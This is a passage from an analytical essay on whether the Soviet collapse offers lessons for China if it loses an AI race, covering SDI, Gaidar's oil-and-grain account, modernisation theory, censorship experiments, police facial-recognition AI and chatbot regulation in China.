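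Soviet leaders accepted this slowly. Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985 and at first increased military spending. In October 1986 he warned the Politburo, the party's top body, that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". In December 1988, after his attempt to speed up the economy had failed, he announced that he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops. Many conservative officials disliked Gorbachev's ideas but went along with the retreat because they could not deny the figures, which is good evidence that the economic pressure was real.

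### What the archives show about Star Wars

In March 1983 Reagan announced the *Strategic Defense Initiative* (SDI), a research programme to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Critics called it Star Wars. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that many Americans believe the Soviet Union wore itself out trying to match SDI, and that the programme's first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, thinks it played some role in the Soviet collapse.

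Soviet documents give little support to the stronger version of this story. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the party leadership on the defence industry. In July 1985 the government approved two large programmes to match SDI. But the most expensive projects in them, such as Moscow's missile defences and the Energiya rocket, were older than SDI, and weapons designers had included them to secure their funding. Most of the other projects never got beyond plans on paper. The most dramatic product was Skif, a mock-up of a laser battle station, which the Soviet Union launched in May 1987. A software error kept it from reaching orbit, and work on it stopped within months.

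By then the military had found a cheaper response to SDI. Soviet scientists had concluded that nobody was likely to have even prototype laser weapons before about 2000. Engineers proposed missiles that would burn their fuel faster, spin to spread a laser's heat, or split early in flight into as many as ten targets. In 1987 the leadership approved a set of these plans and stopped making limits on SDI a condition for cutting nuclear weapons. Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response added substantially to the military burden. He thinks SDI delayed disarmament, because at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 Moscow offered deep cuts and then withdrew them when Reagan refused to limit the programme.

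Records of plans and budgets can't fully show what people feared. Gorbachev gave his warning to the Politburo a week before Reykjavik, and SDI may have strengthened his fear of falling behind, but it did not bankrupt his country. The Soviet Union had no hope of matching the American system and planned to defeat it with decoys and faster missiles. Fearon expects nuclear powers to respond to AI in much the same way.

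### Four events that people merge

Brooks and Wohlforth warn that they are explaining a change in foreign policy and not the collapse of the Soviet Union. Their own comparison with Britain illustrates the difference. From 1893 to 1913 the British economy grew by 56% and the German economy by 90%, which led Britain to reduce its commitments abroad. The British state did not fall. The Soviet story contains at least four events:

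1. **Decline:** from the mid-1970s the economy slowed sharply and fell further behind.
2. **Reform:** in June 1987 a new law let state enterprises make many of their own decisions. In September 1988 Gorbachev closed the party departments that directed industry, which the Hoover Institution dates as the end of the planned economy.
3. **The party's loss of power:** the party allowed contested elections in 1989 and gave up its legal monopoly on power in March 1990. After hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, suspended the party and then banned it.
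4. **The break-up:** Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, other republics followed, and the Soviet flag came down from the Kremlin on 25 December 1991.

Backward technology contributed directly to the decline and gave reformers a strong argument. It could have caused the last two events only if decline made Gorbachev's particular reforms unavoidable, or if any reform would have ended the same way.

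### Gorbachev's choices

The historian Stephen Kotkin doubts that decline made collapse unavoidable. He describes the Soviet Union before Gorbachev as "lethargically stable" and thinks its leaders could have kept it going for decades. In *Armageddon averted*, he attributes the collapse to the old communist dream of "socialism with a human face", not to military competition. Gorbachev believed in that dream and took the system apart while trying to improve it.

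Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) also blames the reforms. The 1987 law let managers set up their own banks and trading companies. They could buy state goods at low official prices and resell them at market prices. In 1990 a trader could buy three tons of crude oil for about a dollar and sell it abroad for $300. Gorbachev had also restricted alcohol sales, which had provided a significant part of the state's revenue. The budget deficit grew from 2.4% of national output in 1986 to 14% in 1990.

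The state still had four million soldiers in 1991, but Gorbachev was reluctant to use them against his own people. When Soviet troops killed fourteen civilians in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, that January, he did not order a wider crackdown. According to *A ship without a captain* in Engelsberg Ideas, Zubok calls his aversion to force admirable in a person but "a huge political flaw" in a leader. Kotkin praises the leadership's "principled restraint". In *Decline and Fall* (2002), Anderson finds Kotkin's emphasis on idealism unconvincing and thinks self-preservation mattered more. Officials who were getting rich from state property had less reason to risk their lives for the state.

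It is doubtful that other leaders could have saved the Soviet Union by introducing markets without democracy, as China did, although Zubok thinks they could have. China had three advantages that the Soviet Union lacked. About 80% of its people lived in the countryside when its reforms began, so the government could start by letting families farm for themselves. Foreign investors were looking for cheap labour, and the Cultural Revolution had weakened the officials who might have blocked reform.

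### Grain, oil and money

Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's economic reforms after 1991, thought the Soviet government ran out of money. His paper *The Soviet Collapse* begins with Stalin's seizure of peasant land around 1930, which ruined Soviet farming. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, the state could obtain only about 65 million tons of grain a year, while the cities gained 80 million people. The country became the world's largest grain importer. Few foreigners wanted its machines, so it paid mainly with oil and gas. Its premier, Aleksey Kosygin, used to ask the head of a Siberian oil company for an extra three million tons of oil because "the situation with the bread is awful".

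In September 1985 Saudi Arabia announced that it would stop holding back production to support the oil price. The price collapsed, which cost the Soviet Union about $20 billion a year by Gaidar's estimate. Soviet leaders could have demanded hard currency from their allies for oil, imported less food or cut military industry, but they thought each of these too dangerous, so they borrowed. In 1989 they sought a large loan from 300 banks, and only five were willing to take part.

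After that, only Western governments could provide the $100 billion that Gorbachev needed, and they would not have paid it to a government that was shooting demonstrators. In Gaidar's view, this is why Moscow let its Eastern European allies fall and why the coup of August 1991 was hopeless. The coup's leaders might have found a division willing to clear the streets, but they would still have had no grain for the cities.

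The Soviet Union would have been less exposed to cheap oil if it could have sold good machines or computers abroad. This is probably the best argument that backward technology helped cause the collapse itself. But Stalin's farm policy caused the grain shortage, and the Saudi government's decision had nothing to do with computing. Gaidar also rejected the theory that Reagan's arms race caused the fall, according to City Journal.

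### Why the country broke apart

Debt and inflation seldom break up a state. Beissinger (2023), in *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*, cites a study of financial crises in 69 countries from 1900 to 2011. In that study, 94% of the countries had a period of runaway inflation and 72% had a domestic debt crisis, but fewer than 7% of the cases led to a coup attempt or mass revolt, let alone a break-up.

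Beissinger puts more weight on *glasnost*, Gorbachev's policy of open debate, and on the nationalism it released. Protesters in one republic encouraged those in the next. By the summer of 1989 revolts had spread so widely that a crackdown had become very difficult, and elections in 1990 gave many of the protesters' demands official backing. Russia's own parliament declared sovereignty that June by 907 votes to 13, a step almost nobody had imagined in 1987. In December 1991 more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence. Beissinger thinks that by early 1991 only massive violence could have held the union together, and the Soviet elite was unwilling to use it.

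Zubok may still be right that earlier force would have worked, since a bloody crackdown in January 1990 kept Azerbaijan from joining the republics that were trying to leave. Either way, the break-up depended on the republics having their own institutions and on a government that let people organise, and America's lead in computing created neither condition.

The United States did not plan the break-up either. When Lithuanian leaders asked the American embassy whether Washington would support their independence, the embassy said no. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". But Bush refused to give Gorbachev the large loans he wanted. His treasury secretary, Nicholas Brady, said that real reform would make the Soviet Union "a third-rate power, which is what we want", according to American Affairs' *Lessons of the Fall*. Washington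 wanted a weaker Soviet Union but was nervous about its collapse, because nobody knew who would end up with the nuclear weapons.

### The communist governments that survived

Communist governments tended to fall in the more advanced countries and survive in the poorer ones, roughly the opposite of what we would expect if backward technology had brought them down. East Germany was among the most advanced communist countries, and its engineers presented a one-megabit memory chip in September 1988, but its government fell the next year. In *Why Communism Did Not Collapse*, Dimitrov counts ten communist regimes in Eastern Europe and Mongolia that collapsed between 1989 and 1991, and five that survived: China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba.

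All five were poorer than the Soviet Union and further behind in technology. Gaidar compares China in 1980 with the Soviet Union in 1930, judging by income per person and the share of people living in cities. Growth alone cannot explain why these regimes survived. Gallagher and Hanson point out that China and Vietnam combined repression with strong growth, but Cuba and North Korea survived severe economic trouble. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third after it lost Soviet aid, and a famine in North Korea killed hundreds of thousands of people.

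One difference is that most Eastern European governments had depended on the Soviet army, and they fell once people realised it would not intervene. Another is how the governments gained power. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues examined authoritarian regimes from 1900 to 2015 and found that those that began in violent social revolutions were especially durable.

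Levitsky and Way (2022) explain this durability by what happens after the revolution. Radical new governments make powerful enemies at home and abroad, and often have to fight to survive. Those that win emerge with a disciplined ruling party and security forces loyal to it. They have also destroyed the groups that could have organised an opposition, such as landowners, independent churches or the old army. When a crisis comes much later, few leaders defect, soldiers obey, and people who want change have nobody to organise them. Levitsky and Way add that the Chinese party kept power through the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, either of which might have ended an ordinary dictatorship.

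The theory fits China in June 1989, when Deng Xiaoping and other veterans of the revolution ordered the army into Beijing and most of it obeyed. It fits the Soviet collapse in 1991 less well, because the Soviet Union was also a revolutionary regime. By then Communists had ruled Russia for 74 years, and the men who had fought the revolution were dead. Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was born in 1931. China's Communist Party has now ruled for 77 years and has also lost its founding generation, so its revolutionary origins are a weaker reason to expect it to survive a crisis today than they were in 1989.

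### How today's China differs

China's present position is a better reason to doubt a repeat of the Soviet collapse.

| | Soviet Union in its last decades | China in the mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Economy compared with America's | 57% at most, in 1970 | About two-thirds at market exchange rates, and larger than America's after adjusting for prices |
| Growth | About 1–2% a year in 1987–89, then a slump | About 5% a year by official figures, but slowing |
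| Military spending | 15–20% of national output | 1.7% |
| Exports | Mainly oil, gas and other raw materials | Mainly manufactured goods, with a trade surplus above $1 trillion in 2025 |
| Largest ethnic group | Russians, about half the population | Han Chinese, about 91% |
| Party control | Gave up its monopoly in 1990 | Keeps its monopoly and commands the army directly |

China is especially unlikely to break up because its ethnic makeup differs from the Soviet Union's. Tibet and Xinjiang have strong identities of their own and cover about 30% of China's territory, but only about 2% of the population lives there. If both left, China would still have nearly all of its people. In the Soviet Union, the largest nation, Russia, turned against the central government.

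The economic comparison is less one-sided. China can sell its products almost anywhere, so it is in no danger of soon running short of foreign currency as the Soviet Union did. But its factories rely on foreign customers, and a determined coalition could hurt it by closing its markets, which was hardly possible with the isolated Soviet Union. Like the Soviet Union, China also depends on foreign chip technology and imports a lot of food. A long slump after a defeat in AI could cause serious unrest, though China would start from a much stronger position than the Soviet Union did and would not need to overhaul its foreign policy to gain access to world trade.

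### What Chinese leaders learned

Soon after the Berlin Wall fell, Deng Xiaoping's son told a journalist, "My father thinks Gorbachev is an idiot." Deng wanted to reform the economy while the party kept political control, and Gorbachev had loosened that control before his economic reforms had produced results.

Chinese researchers spent years studying the Soviet collapse and blamed many causes, including a stagnant economy, corruption and the cost of the arms race. Xi Jinping has emphasised belief and discipline. According to a leaked account, he told officials in Guangdong in December 2012, weeks after becoming party leader, that the Soviet party fell because its members had lost their convictions. It had more members than China's party in proportion to the population, he said, but when the crisis came "nobody was a real man" and nobody resisted. He also blamed the separation of the army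 from the party, which he said had left the party unable to defend itself.

In January 2013 Xi Jinping said that Soviet critics had been allowed to discredit Lenin, Stalin and the Soviet party's whole history until nobody knew what to believe. Chinese party officials call this "historical nihilism". That April, party leaders issued an internal directive, Document No. 9, telling officials to resist it, along with constitutional democracy and Western ideas of a free press.

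This reading suits a leader who wants more control, and it plays down the debt and empty shops that made Soviet citizens angry. It still matters for forecasts, because Xi's successors may well believe it too. Leaders who think Gorbachev fell because he relaxed control would probably respond to defeat in AI with tighter censorship and more purges, at least at first. Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope a clear American lead would make Beijing accept a bargain. Beijing might accept one on weapons or trade, as Gorbachev did, and still become harsher at home.

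Xi's control of the army is hard to judge from outside. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two generals who ranked directly below Xi in the military command. Such purges show that Xi can remove almost anyone, but they also suggest that he does not trust the people he would depend on in a crisis like that of August 1991.

### Russia after 1991

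For a few years Russia looked like a success for liberalisation, with competitive elections, a lively press and a president who admired the West. But its economic output fell by about 40% in the 1990s, and many Russians blamed the rapid move to markets, known as shock therapy. Anderson explains that Kotkin places more of the blame on what the Soviet Union left behind, especially wasteful factories and officials nobody could restrain.

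Many of those officials stayed. According to the Hoover Institution, people who had held senior posts in the Soviet system filled about two thirds of the top positions in Russian business and government after privatisation. The security services survived under new names. In October 1993 Yeltsin ended a dispute with parliament by having tanks fire on its building, then introduced a constitution that gave the president much more power. When he stepped down at the end of 1999, he handed the presidency to Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer. Putin brought television, the regions and the richest businessmen under his control, and in 2020 he changed the constitution so he could stay in office until 2036.

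The other republics had lost the same technology race, but they developed very differently afterwards. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became democracies and joined the European Union and NATO in 2004. Uzbekistan's last Communist Party chief, Islam Karimov, became president and ruled until he died in 2016.

The American victory did not settle the rivalry for good. In a 2006 lecture, Gaidar estimated that at least 80% of Russians believed the Soviet Union had been a dynamic superpower until usurpers ruined it with their reforms. He compared this belief to the legend in Germany after the First World War that traitors at home had caused the country's defeat. Russia had kept its nuclear weapons, and when Putin invaded Ukraine in 2022, he used the threat of them to discourage the West from intervening.

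## Does advanced technology loosen or strengthen one-party rule?

China's Communist Party could also lose power without China losing the AI race, if AI changes Chinese society from within. American leaders once expected trade and the internet to have a similar effect.

### Clinton's prediction

In March 2000, President Clinton wanted Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations so that American companies would benefit when China joined the World Trade Organization. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) also made a political case. Most Chinese people had long depended on the state for their jobs, homes, schools and clinics. He argued that as they left state-run workplaces, the government would have fewer ways to control them, and that people with economic freedom would "demand a greater say".

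Clinton expected the internet to add to the pressure on China's leaders. The number of internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year. He wished Beijing good luck with its attempts to crack down, which he said was "sort of like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". Joining the WTO would not create a free society overnight or guarantee political reform, but he thought it would make China's leaders face the choice of whether to reform sooner. He also quoted Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, who supported the deal.

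China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Clinton was largely right about the economy, where private companies now employ most urban workers, and right that nearly everyone would get online. But the party kept its monopoly on power. In 2018 it removed the limit on presidential terms, and in 2021 a Hong Kong court gave Martin Lee a suspended prison sentence for his part in an unauthorised march.

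### Does wealth produce democracy?

Clinton was relying on *modernisation theory*, the idea that countries become democratic as they develop. Its best-known statement is Lipset's *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), which argues that richer countries are more likely to sustain democracy.

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) distinguishes creating a democracy from sustaining one. Development might bring dictatorships down. Alternatively, dictatorships might fall for unrelated reasons, such as a lost war or the death of their founder, and the democracies that followed might last only in rich countries. Most rich countries would end up democratic either way.

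Their data on 135 countries from 1950 to 1990 favour the second explanation. A democracy had a 12.5% chance of falling in any given year if income per person was below $1,000 in 1985 prices. No democracy fell at an income above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. Dictatorships had no such threshold, and those in Singapore and East Germany survived at incomes above $10,000.

Przeworski and Limongi also explain why growth can easily get too much credit for ending dictatorships. Taiwan was poor in 1961 and elected its president in the mid-1990s after decades of rapid growth. But if its dictatorship had faced just a 2% chance each year of falling for unrelated reasons, it would have had about an even chance of being gone by then even without growth. Their evidence on rich dictatorships is thin, though. They conclude that dictatorships become more stable above about $6,000, but above $7,000 they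 had only 30 years of observations from all countries combined, with one transition.

Treisman (2019), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, used data going back to 1820 and found a stronger link between income and democracy. A country's income is a poor predictor of whether it will democratise in the next year, but a much better one over the next twenty. Over twenty years, a dictatorship with an income of $10,000 per person was 69 percentage points more likely to adopt at least minimally competitive elections than one with $1,000, but only 23 points more likely to become a liberal democracy.

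Treisman argues that wealth makes a country ready for democracy, but something has to trigger the change, most often the departure of a leader. Until then, growth helps the ruler by keeping people content and filling the treasury. Dictatorships can therefore look safest shortly before they fall. Indonesia's income per person tripled under Suharto. His rule seemed secure in 1996, but street protests forced him out two years later.

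By this account, it is too early to call China an exception. Treisman put its income in 2016 at under $15,000 per person, a level at which dictatorship is still common. Above about $25,000, he found only democracies, dictatorships with huge oil revenues, and Singapore. Ten years of 5% growth would turn $15,000 into about $24,400, so China may be approaching the level at which one-party rule would be very unusual. Xi Jinping is 73, and the party will eventually have to replace him.

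However, AI could weaken the link between wealth and democracy. Development seems to encourage democracy because workers gather in cities and organise, more people get an education, and many take jobs that require independent judgment. Governments also have to bargain with people whose wealth is hard to seize. The Gulf monarchies became rich with much less of this change, and their rulers can use oil money to buy support. If China became rich because AI did most of the work, its government might be in a similar position. Nobody has seen an economy like that, but wealth from AI may not have the same political effects as the growth that transformed South Korea and Taiwan.

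### What students did with an uncensored internet

Clinton's joke assumed that people would seek out forbidden information if they could get it. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) tested this with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. The Great Firewall has blocked many foreign websites in China since 2003, including nine of the world's twenty most popular news sites at the time of the experiment. People could get around it with software that cost at most $25 a month, but only about 3% of internet users regularly paid for it.

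In late 2015 Chen and Yang set aside the students who already had such software and randomly divided the rest. Some received nothing, while 963 received one of the best tools free for 18 months. Of these, 650 also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. They were first sent newsletters about blocked websites, then four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find the answers on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition.

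Free access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who received just the tool activated it, whereas 86% of those who won a free video-streaming subscription activated theirs. Active users of the tool spent their time on sites such as Google, YouTube and Facebook, and fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

The newsletters also had little effect, but the quizzes worked. Students began to read the *New York Times* and continued after the payments stopped. Their reading time more than doubled in the week when news broke of the Panama Papers, leaked offshore company records that included relatives of Chinese leaders. At the end of the experiment, 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep their access. Fear therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since $2.50 would hardly persuade a frightened person. Students had underestimated how useful the information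 would be.

Reading it made them more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to want changes in its institutions. In a ranking of all the students on these and similar measures, the median encouraged student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

The news did not spread far. If a student read about a sensitive event, a roommate's chance of answering a question about it correctly rose by 12.7 percentage points. Chen and Yang used these results in a simulation and found that censorship would survive even if many more students had free access. But if every student also received the encouragement, nearly all would eventually become informed.

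The participants were mostly elite students, and the experiment was too small to provoke the government. Beijing would probably have blocked a tool that millions of people were using to read foreign news. But the results help explain why the internet disappointed Clinton. Most people had little interest in getting around the censorship, so the party did not need to make it perfect.

### The king's dilemma

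Many people had expected a different problem to bring down the party. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma", in which tight control holds back innovation and growth, but a ruler who relaxes it may lose power. Developing new technology requires skilled people who can exchange ideas freely, but dictators tend to distrust such people and to spend money on their supporters that could have gone to research.

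The political scientist Jennifer Lind argues in *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (Chatham House, 2025) that China escaped the dilemma by being selective. It invested heavily in education, let students and scientists work abroad, and welcomed foreign companies that brought technology. It allowed private businesses, commercial media and good universities to develop under party supervision. Its censors often slow access to information or bury it under other material, which provokes people less than a ban. Police increasingly act before protests begin, and sometimes leave intimidation to hired enforcers. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of France, Germany and Japan.

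Lind shows convincingly that a one-party state can innovate, but not that it can do so indefinitely. She concedes that China has an ageing population and heavy debts, and that critics think its innovation has done little for productivity. The approach also depends on some openness, which Xi has reduced. In 2020 regulators stopped a huge share sale by Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. This gave other entrepreneurs reason to keep quiet. Still, Chinese AI companies have stayed within months of the American frontier despite censorship.

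AI could make the dilemma easier to manage, because a government that can spot trouble early can safely allow more freedom in business and science.

### Police AI and local protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) looks for evidence that AI and one-party rule strengthen each other. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost three million government purchases. These included 28,023 contracts between police or other security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

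Police bought more AI in the three months after local unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would not show whether it worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Some weather makes protest more likely, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in China, so the researchers tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had a lot of AI.

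An increase of one standard deviation in the AI that police had bought, a large but not extreme difference between places, reduced the effect of protest-prone weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras without AI did not reduce it, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought, which suggests that the results do not simply reflect better-run local governments.

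The size of the effect is uncertain. In the simplest version of the estimate, police AI could have reduced the weather's effect by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half. The news reports also include many small disputes, such as demands for material aid and threats of boycotts. Preventing those is much easier than surviving a national crisis. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

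Another finding is relevant to Amodei's fear that governments will no longer need people to enforce their orders. Police departments that bought AI were hiring fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Facial recognition was replacing some patrols, but departments still needed people to interpret its output and make arrests.

The companies also benefited. Within two years of winning a security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many were for commercial customers. Contracts bring in money and can give companies access to police data, which they can use to improve other products. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, repression increased innovation, the reverse of what the king's dilemma predicts.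 That need not apply to all AI, because police have huge collections of face images but no comparable data for training a model to do science.

### Language models as censors

Facial recognition helps police identify people in the street, and language models can help censors understand what people write. Chinese internet users have long used puns and hints to evade older filters, which search for banned words, but language models can often interpret them.

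In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 pieces of Chinese text, built so that a language model could pick out sensitive material. The texts included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers who extorted money from businesses. Nobody has publicly identified the database's owner. A month earlier, OpenAI had banned users who were working on a tool to watch foreign social media for protests about China, which they claimed sent reports to Chinese security services. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in alarm about China, expects the most capable models to make surveillance like that in Xinjiang cheaper and more pervasive. None of these sources includes a measurement of results like the one Beraja and colleagues made for police AI.

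The government also regulates what chatbots tell their users. Since August 2023, companies that offer them to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from 2024, developers should check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. To satisfy the censors, a chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers to some political questions rather than avoid politics altogether.

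Giving a student a fluent but slightly misleading answer about a banned event could be more effective than blocking websites. The student may be less likely to suspect censorship than if a search had found nothing.

### How AI could weaken an autocracy

*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI could also lead dictators into serious mistakes. Rulers who frighten people into silence end up with false information about the public, and an AI system trained on that information will repeat the errors while making them look objective. The ruler then acts on its advice, people become more careful about what they reveal, and the next system learns from even worse data. Democracies also have problems with biased data, but elections and a free press give them more chances to notice.

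China's official statistics show how this could happen. In June 2023, urban youth unemployment reached a record 21.3%. The government stopped publishing the figure for several months, then resumed with a new method that left out students and gave a lower number. Leaders may still have access to the original data, but outside researchers and the AI systems they train may not.

The problem is more serious the more people conceal their views. Chen and Yang asked some of their students directly whether they completely trusted the central government, and 68.9% said they did not. The others answered through a method that hid each person's reply, and the estimate for them was 69.7%. The students were therefore fairly candid, at least with university researchers who had promised to protect them. AI can also learn from payments, journeys and private messages, which are harder to fake than a loyal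 opinion. It might give leaders a better picture of the public than their own officials do.

Leaders in Beijing learn from local protests which officials are corrupt or incompetent, and some scholars think the party tolerates news of protests for this reason. If police use AI to prevent a protest and nobody deals with the complaint behind it, the leadership loses that warning.

Another weakness is that the party may not trust AI. In 2017 Tencent removed a chatbot from its messaging service after it told users that it did not love the Communist Party. Developers have since become much better at controlling what models say, but an AI agent that runs a government office could do more damage than a chatbot. If officials adopted AI slowly because they feared losing control, they would limit both its benefits and its use for repression.

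Mass unemployment may be the most serious danger to the party, which has long promised rising living standards. Di Dongsheng expects AI to replace many of China's science and engineering graduates, and educated young people without work have helped start many revolutions. But the same AI could also make the economy grow, giving the government more money for pensions and subsidies. The party would struggle more to survive a recession than unemployment in a boom, but Treisman finds that even economic crises tend to bring democracy only when they also force out the leader.

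### The protests of November 2022

China's Covid rules tested both views. To enforce them, the government required people to carry phone apps that showed a green, yellow or red health code and controlled where they could go. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red to keep them from protesting about frozen bank deposits.

That worked against a small group whose members the officials could list. It didn't help them in November, after at least ten people died in an apartment fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Many people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, holding up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi and the party to step down. Videos spread faster than censors could delete them. People knew about lockdowns without reading foreign news, and they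 knew that their neighbours were angry too.

On 7 December the government dropped most of the rules. The protests were probably not the only reason, since the government had begun relaxing the rules on 11 November and the virus was already spreading out of control. Meanwhile, police used phone location data to find people who had been at the protests, searched phones for foreign apps, and quietly detained some participants, and the demonstrations stopped.

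Lind counts the episode in the party's favour, because observers had wrongly expected anger over the Covid rules to endanger it. Surveillance helped the police to end the protests and punish people afterwards. But it did not prevent the protests, and vast amounts of data on people's health and movements did not prevent a disastrous reopening. The government lifted the rules in winter, when many old people were not fully vaccinated, and outside researchers estimate that more than a million people died within a few months. Better data might not have helped if Xi was unwilling to abandon a policy so closely linked to him.

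The protests also suggest that police AI is most useful against a few organisers, and less useful when people in many cities become angry about the same thing in the same week. Better AI could help police respond to widespread protests by predicting where crowds will form, but officers would still have to confront them.

### Tools the state cannot block

Amodei hopes that AI will also help citizens, by giving them information their governments can't block and helping them organise. Chen and Yang's results support this hope more than they might seem to. Access alone achieved little, but a small push to read changed what students believed. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. A good AI assistant could do that in an ordinary conversation, without waiting for the user to become curious about politics.

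The assistant would first have to reach people. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and the Great Firewall would hinder access if they did. Most Chinese people use Chinese assistants, which follow the censors' rules. If those are good enough for work and homework, few users will bother to look for another, just as few students bothered to activate a free tool.

Open-weight models are harder to keep out, because a person who has downloaded one can run it without an internet connection. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Others can therefore remove the censorship from models that Chinese companies publish. A user could learn about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown from a downloaded model, but not about a strike last week, because the model contains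 no information from after its training. The most capable models also need more powerful hardware than a phone, and a government that controls phone software could use it to search for forbidden files.

Helping people to organise is harder still. An assistant that connected discontented people would be an attractive target for the police, who could use AI to pose as discontented people themselves. Once a group met in public, facial recognition could identify its members. Knowing more made the students in Chen and Yang's study more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more willing to protest.

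## What happens to governments when a great power wins or loses

A contest between great powers can also change other countries' governments. After both world wars and the Cold War, many countries that were not leading powers adopted political systems like the winners'. If AI shifted power between the United States and China as abruptly as those conflicts did, other countries' governments might change too, and perhaps the loser's.

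### How the winner's system spreads

In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky calls a sudden shift of power among the leading states a *hegemonic shock*, and argues that such shocks set off the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism in three ways. A winner can force its system on other countries (coercion), as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945. It can reward countries that adopt its system (inducement), as the United States did with Marshall Plan aid to Western Europe. Other countries can also copy the winner's system on their own, because the contest seems to have shown which system works better (emulation).

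Emulation mattered most after the First World War. The United States did little to promote democracy in Europe, yet more than a dozen new states there adopted democratic institutions such as parliaments and universal suffrage. In a 2017 summary of his book *Aftershocks*, Gunitsky explains that the alternatives looked worse, since absolute monarchy seemed finished and communist Russia was fighting a civil war.

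Fascism gained in a similar way in the 1930s, when Germany recovered quickly from the Depression and many people blamed the American system for causing it. Kyle Lascurettes, a reviewer in Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*, points out that Germany never overtook the United States in power during those years. Its apparent success was enough to attract imitators. A country that seems to be winning the AI race might likewise gain them, whatever the real gap.

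Gunitsky tested the theory on about 7,000 observations, one per country per year, from 1900 to 2000. He used an index of national strength to calculate each leading power's share of the total, then compared changes in that share with countries' scores on a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). Countries tended to become more democratic after the American share rose and less democratic after the Soviet share rose. His statistical appendix, *Robustness Checks*, finds much the same pattern when national income replaces the index. The result for Nazi Germany relies on only about 500 observations, and in one version of the analysis it could easily be due to chance.

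The average effect is small. In one version of the calculation, if the American share rose by two percentage points a year for five years, the average country's score would be about a quarter of a point higher. The average would rise by about as much if one country in forty rose by half the length of the scale and the rest stayed unchanged. The figure probably understates the waves, because the calculation treats the worldwide share of democracies as a separate influence.

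Gunitsky's theory is about what happens to countries other than the leading powers, so it gives much stronger support to predictions that the winner's norms will spread abroad than to predictions that the loser's own government will fall. The Soviet case is weak evidence that losing power brings down a government, because it is unclear whether the loss of power or the political change came first. By the index Gunitsky uses, the Soviet Union was still stronger than the United States in the mid-1980s, and most of its decline came between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in Eastern Europe had started to fall. Lascurettes suspects that the political changes partly caused the loss of power. Gunitsky is willing to accept that Soviet reforms caused the sudden loss of power, but says the effect on other countries was similar either way.

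Russia's earlier defeat by Japan, in the war of 1904–05, is a better guide to what happens to a loser that nobody occupies. *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (Gunitsky, 2014) describes how the defeat turned officers, industrialists and nationalists against the tsar. Revolution broke out, and he had to concede an elected parliament. Reformers in Iran took heart because the only Asian country with a constitution had beaten the only major Western power without one. The Ottoman Empire, Portugal and China had constitutional revolutions by 1912. But the tsar's army recovered. By 1907 he had weakened the new parliament and felt strong enough to help Iran's monarchy against reformers there. He fell in 1917, during a far larger war.

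### Why the waves recede

Almost all the democracies created after 1918 in central and eastern Europe had become dictatorships by 1939. Gunitsky compares such waves to a stock market bubble, in which the forces that push democracy into unprepared countries soon weaken. He gives four reasons:

- The groups that united to overthrow the old rulers start to quarrel over taxes, wages and minority rights.
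- Surviving autocrats learn from the ones who fell, and suppress protests earlier.
- People who expected their own revolution to go as well as a neighbour's discover that conditions at home are worse.
- The winning power loses interest, or the strength to keep up the pressure.

Dictatorships that spread in the same way did not fade like this. Foreign armies destroyed the fascist ones, and the Soviet army kept the communist ones in place until Moscow stopped using it.

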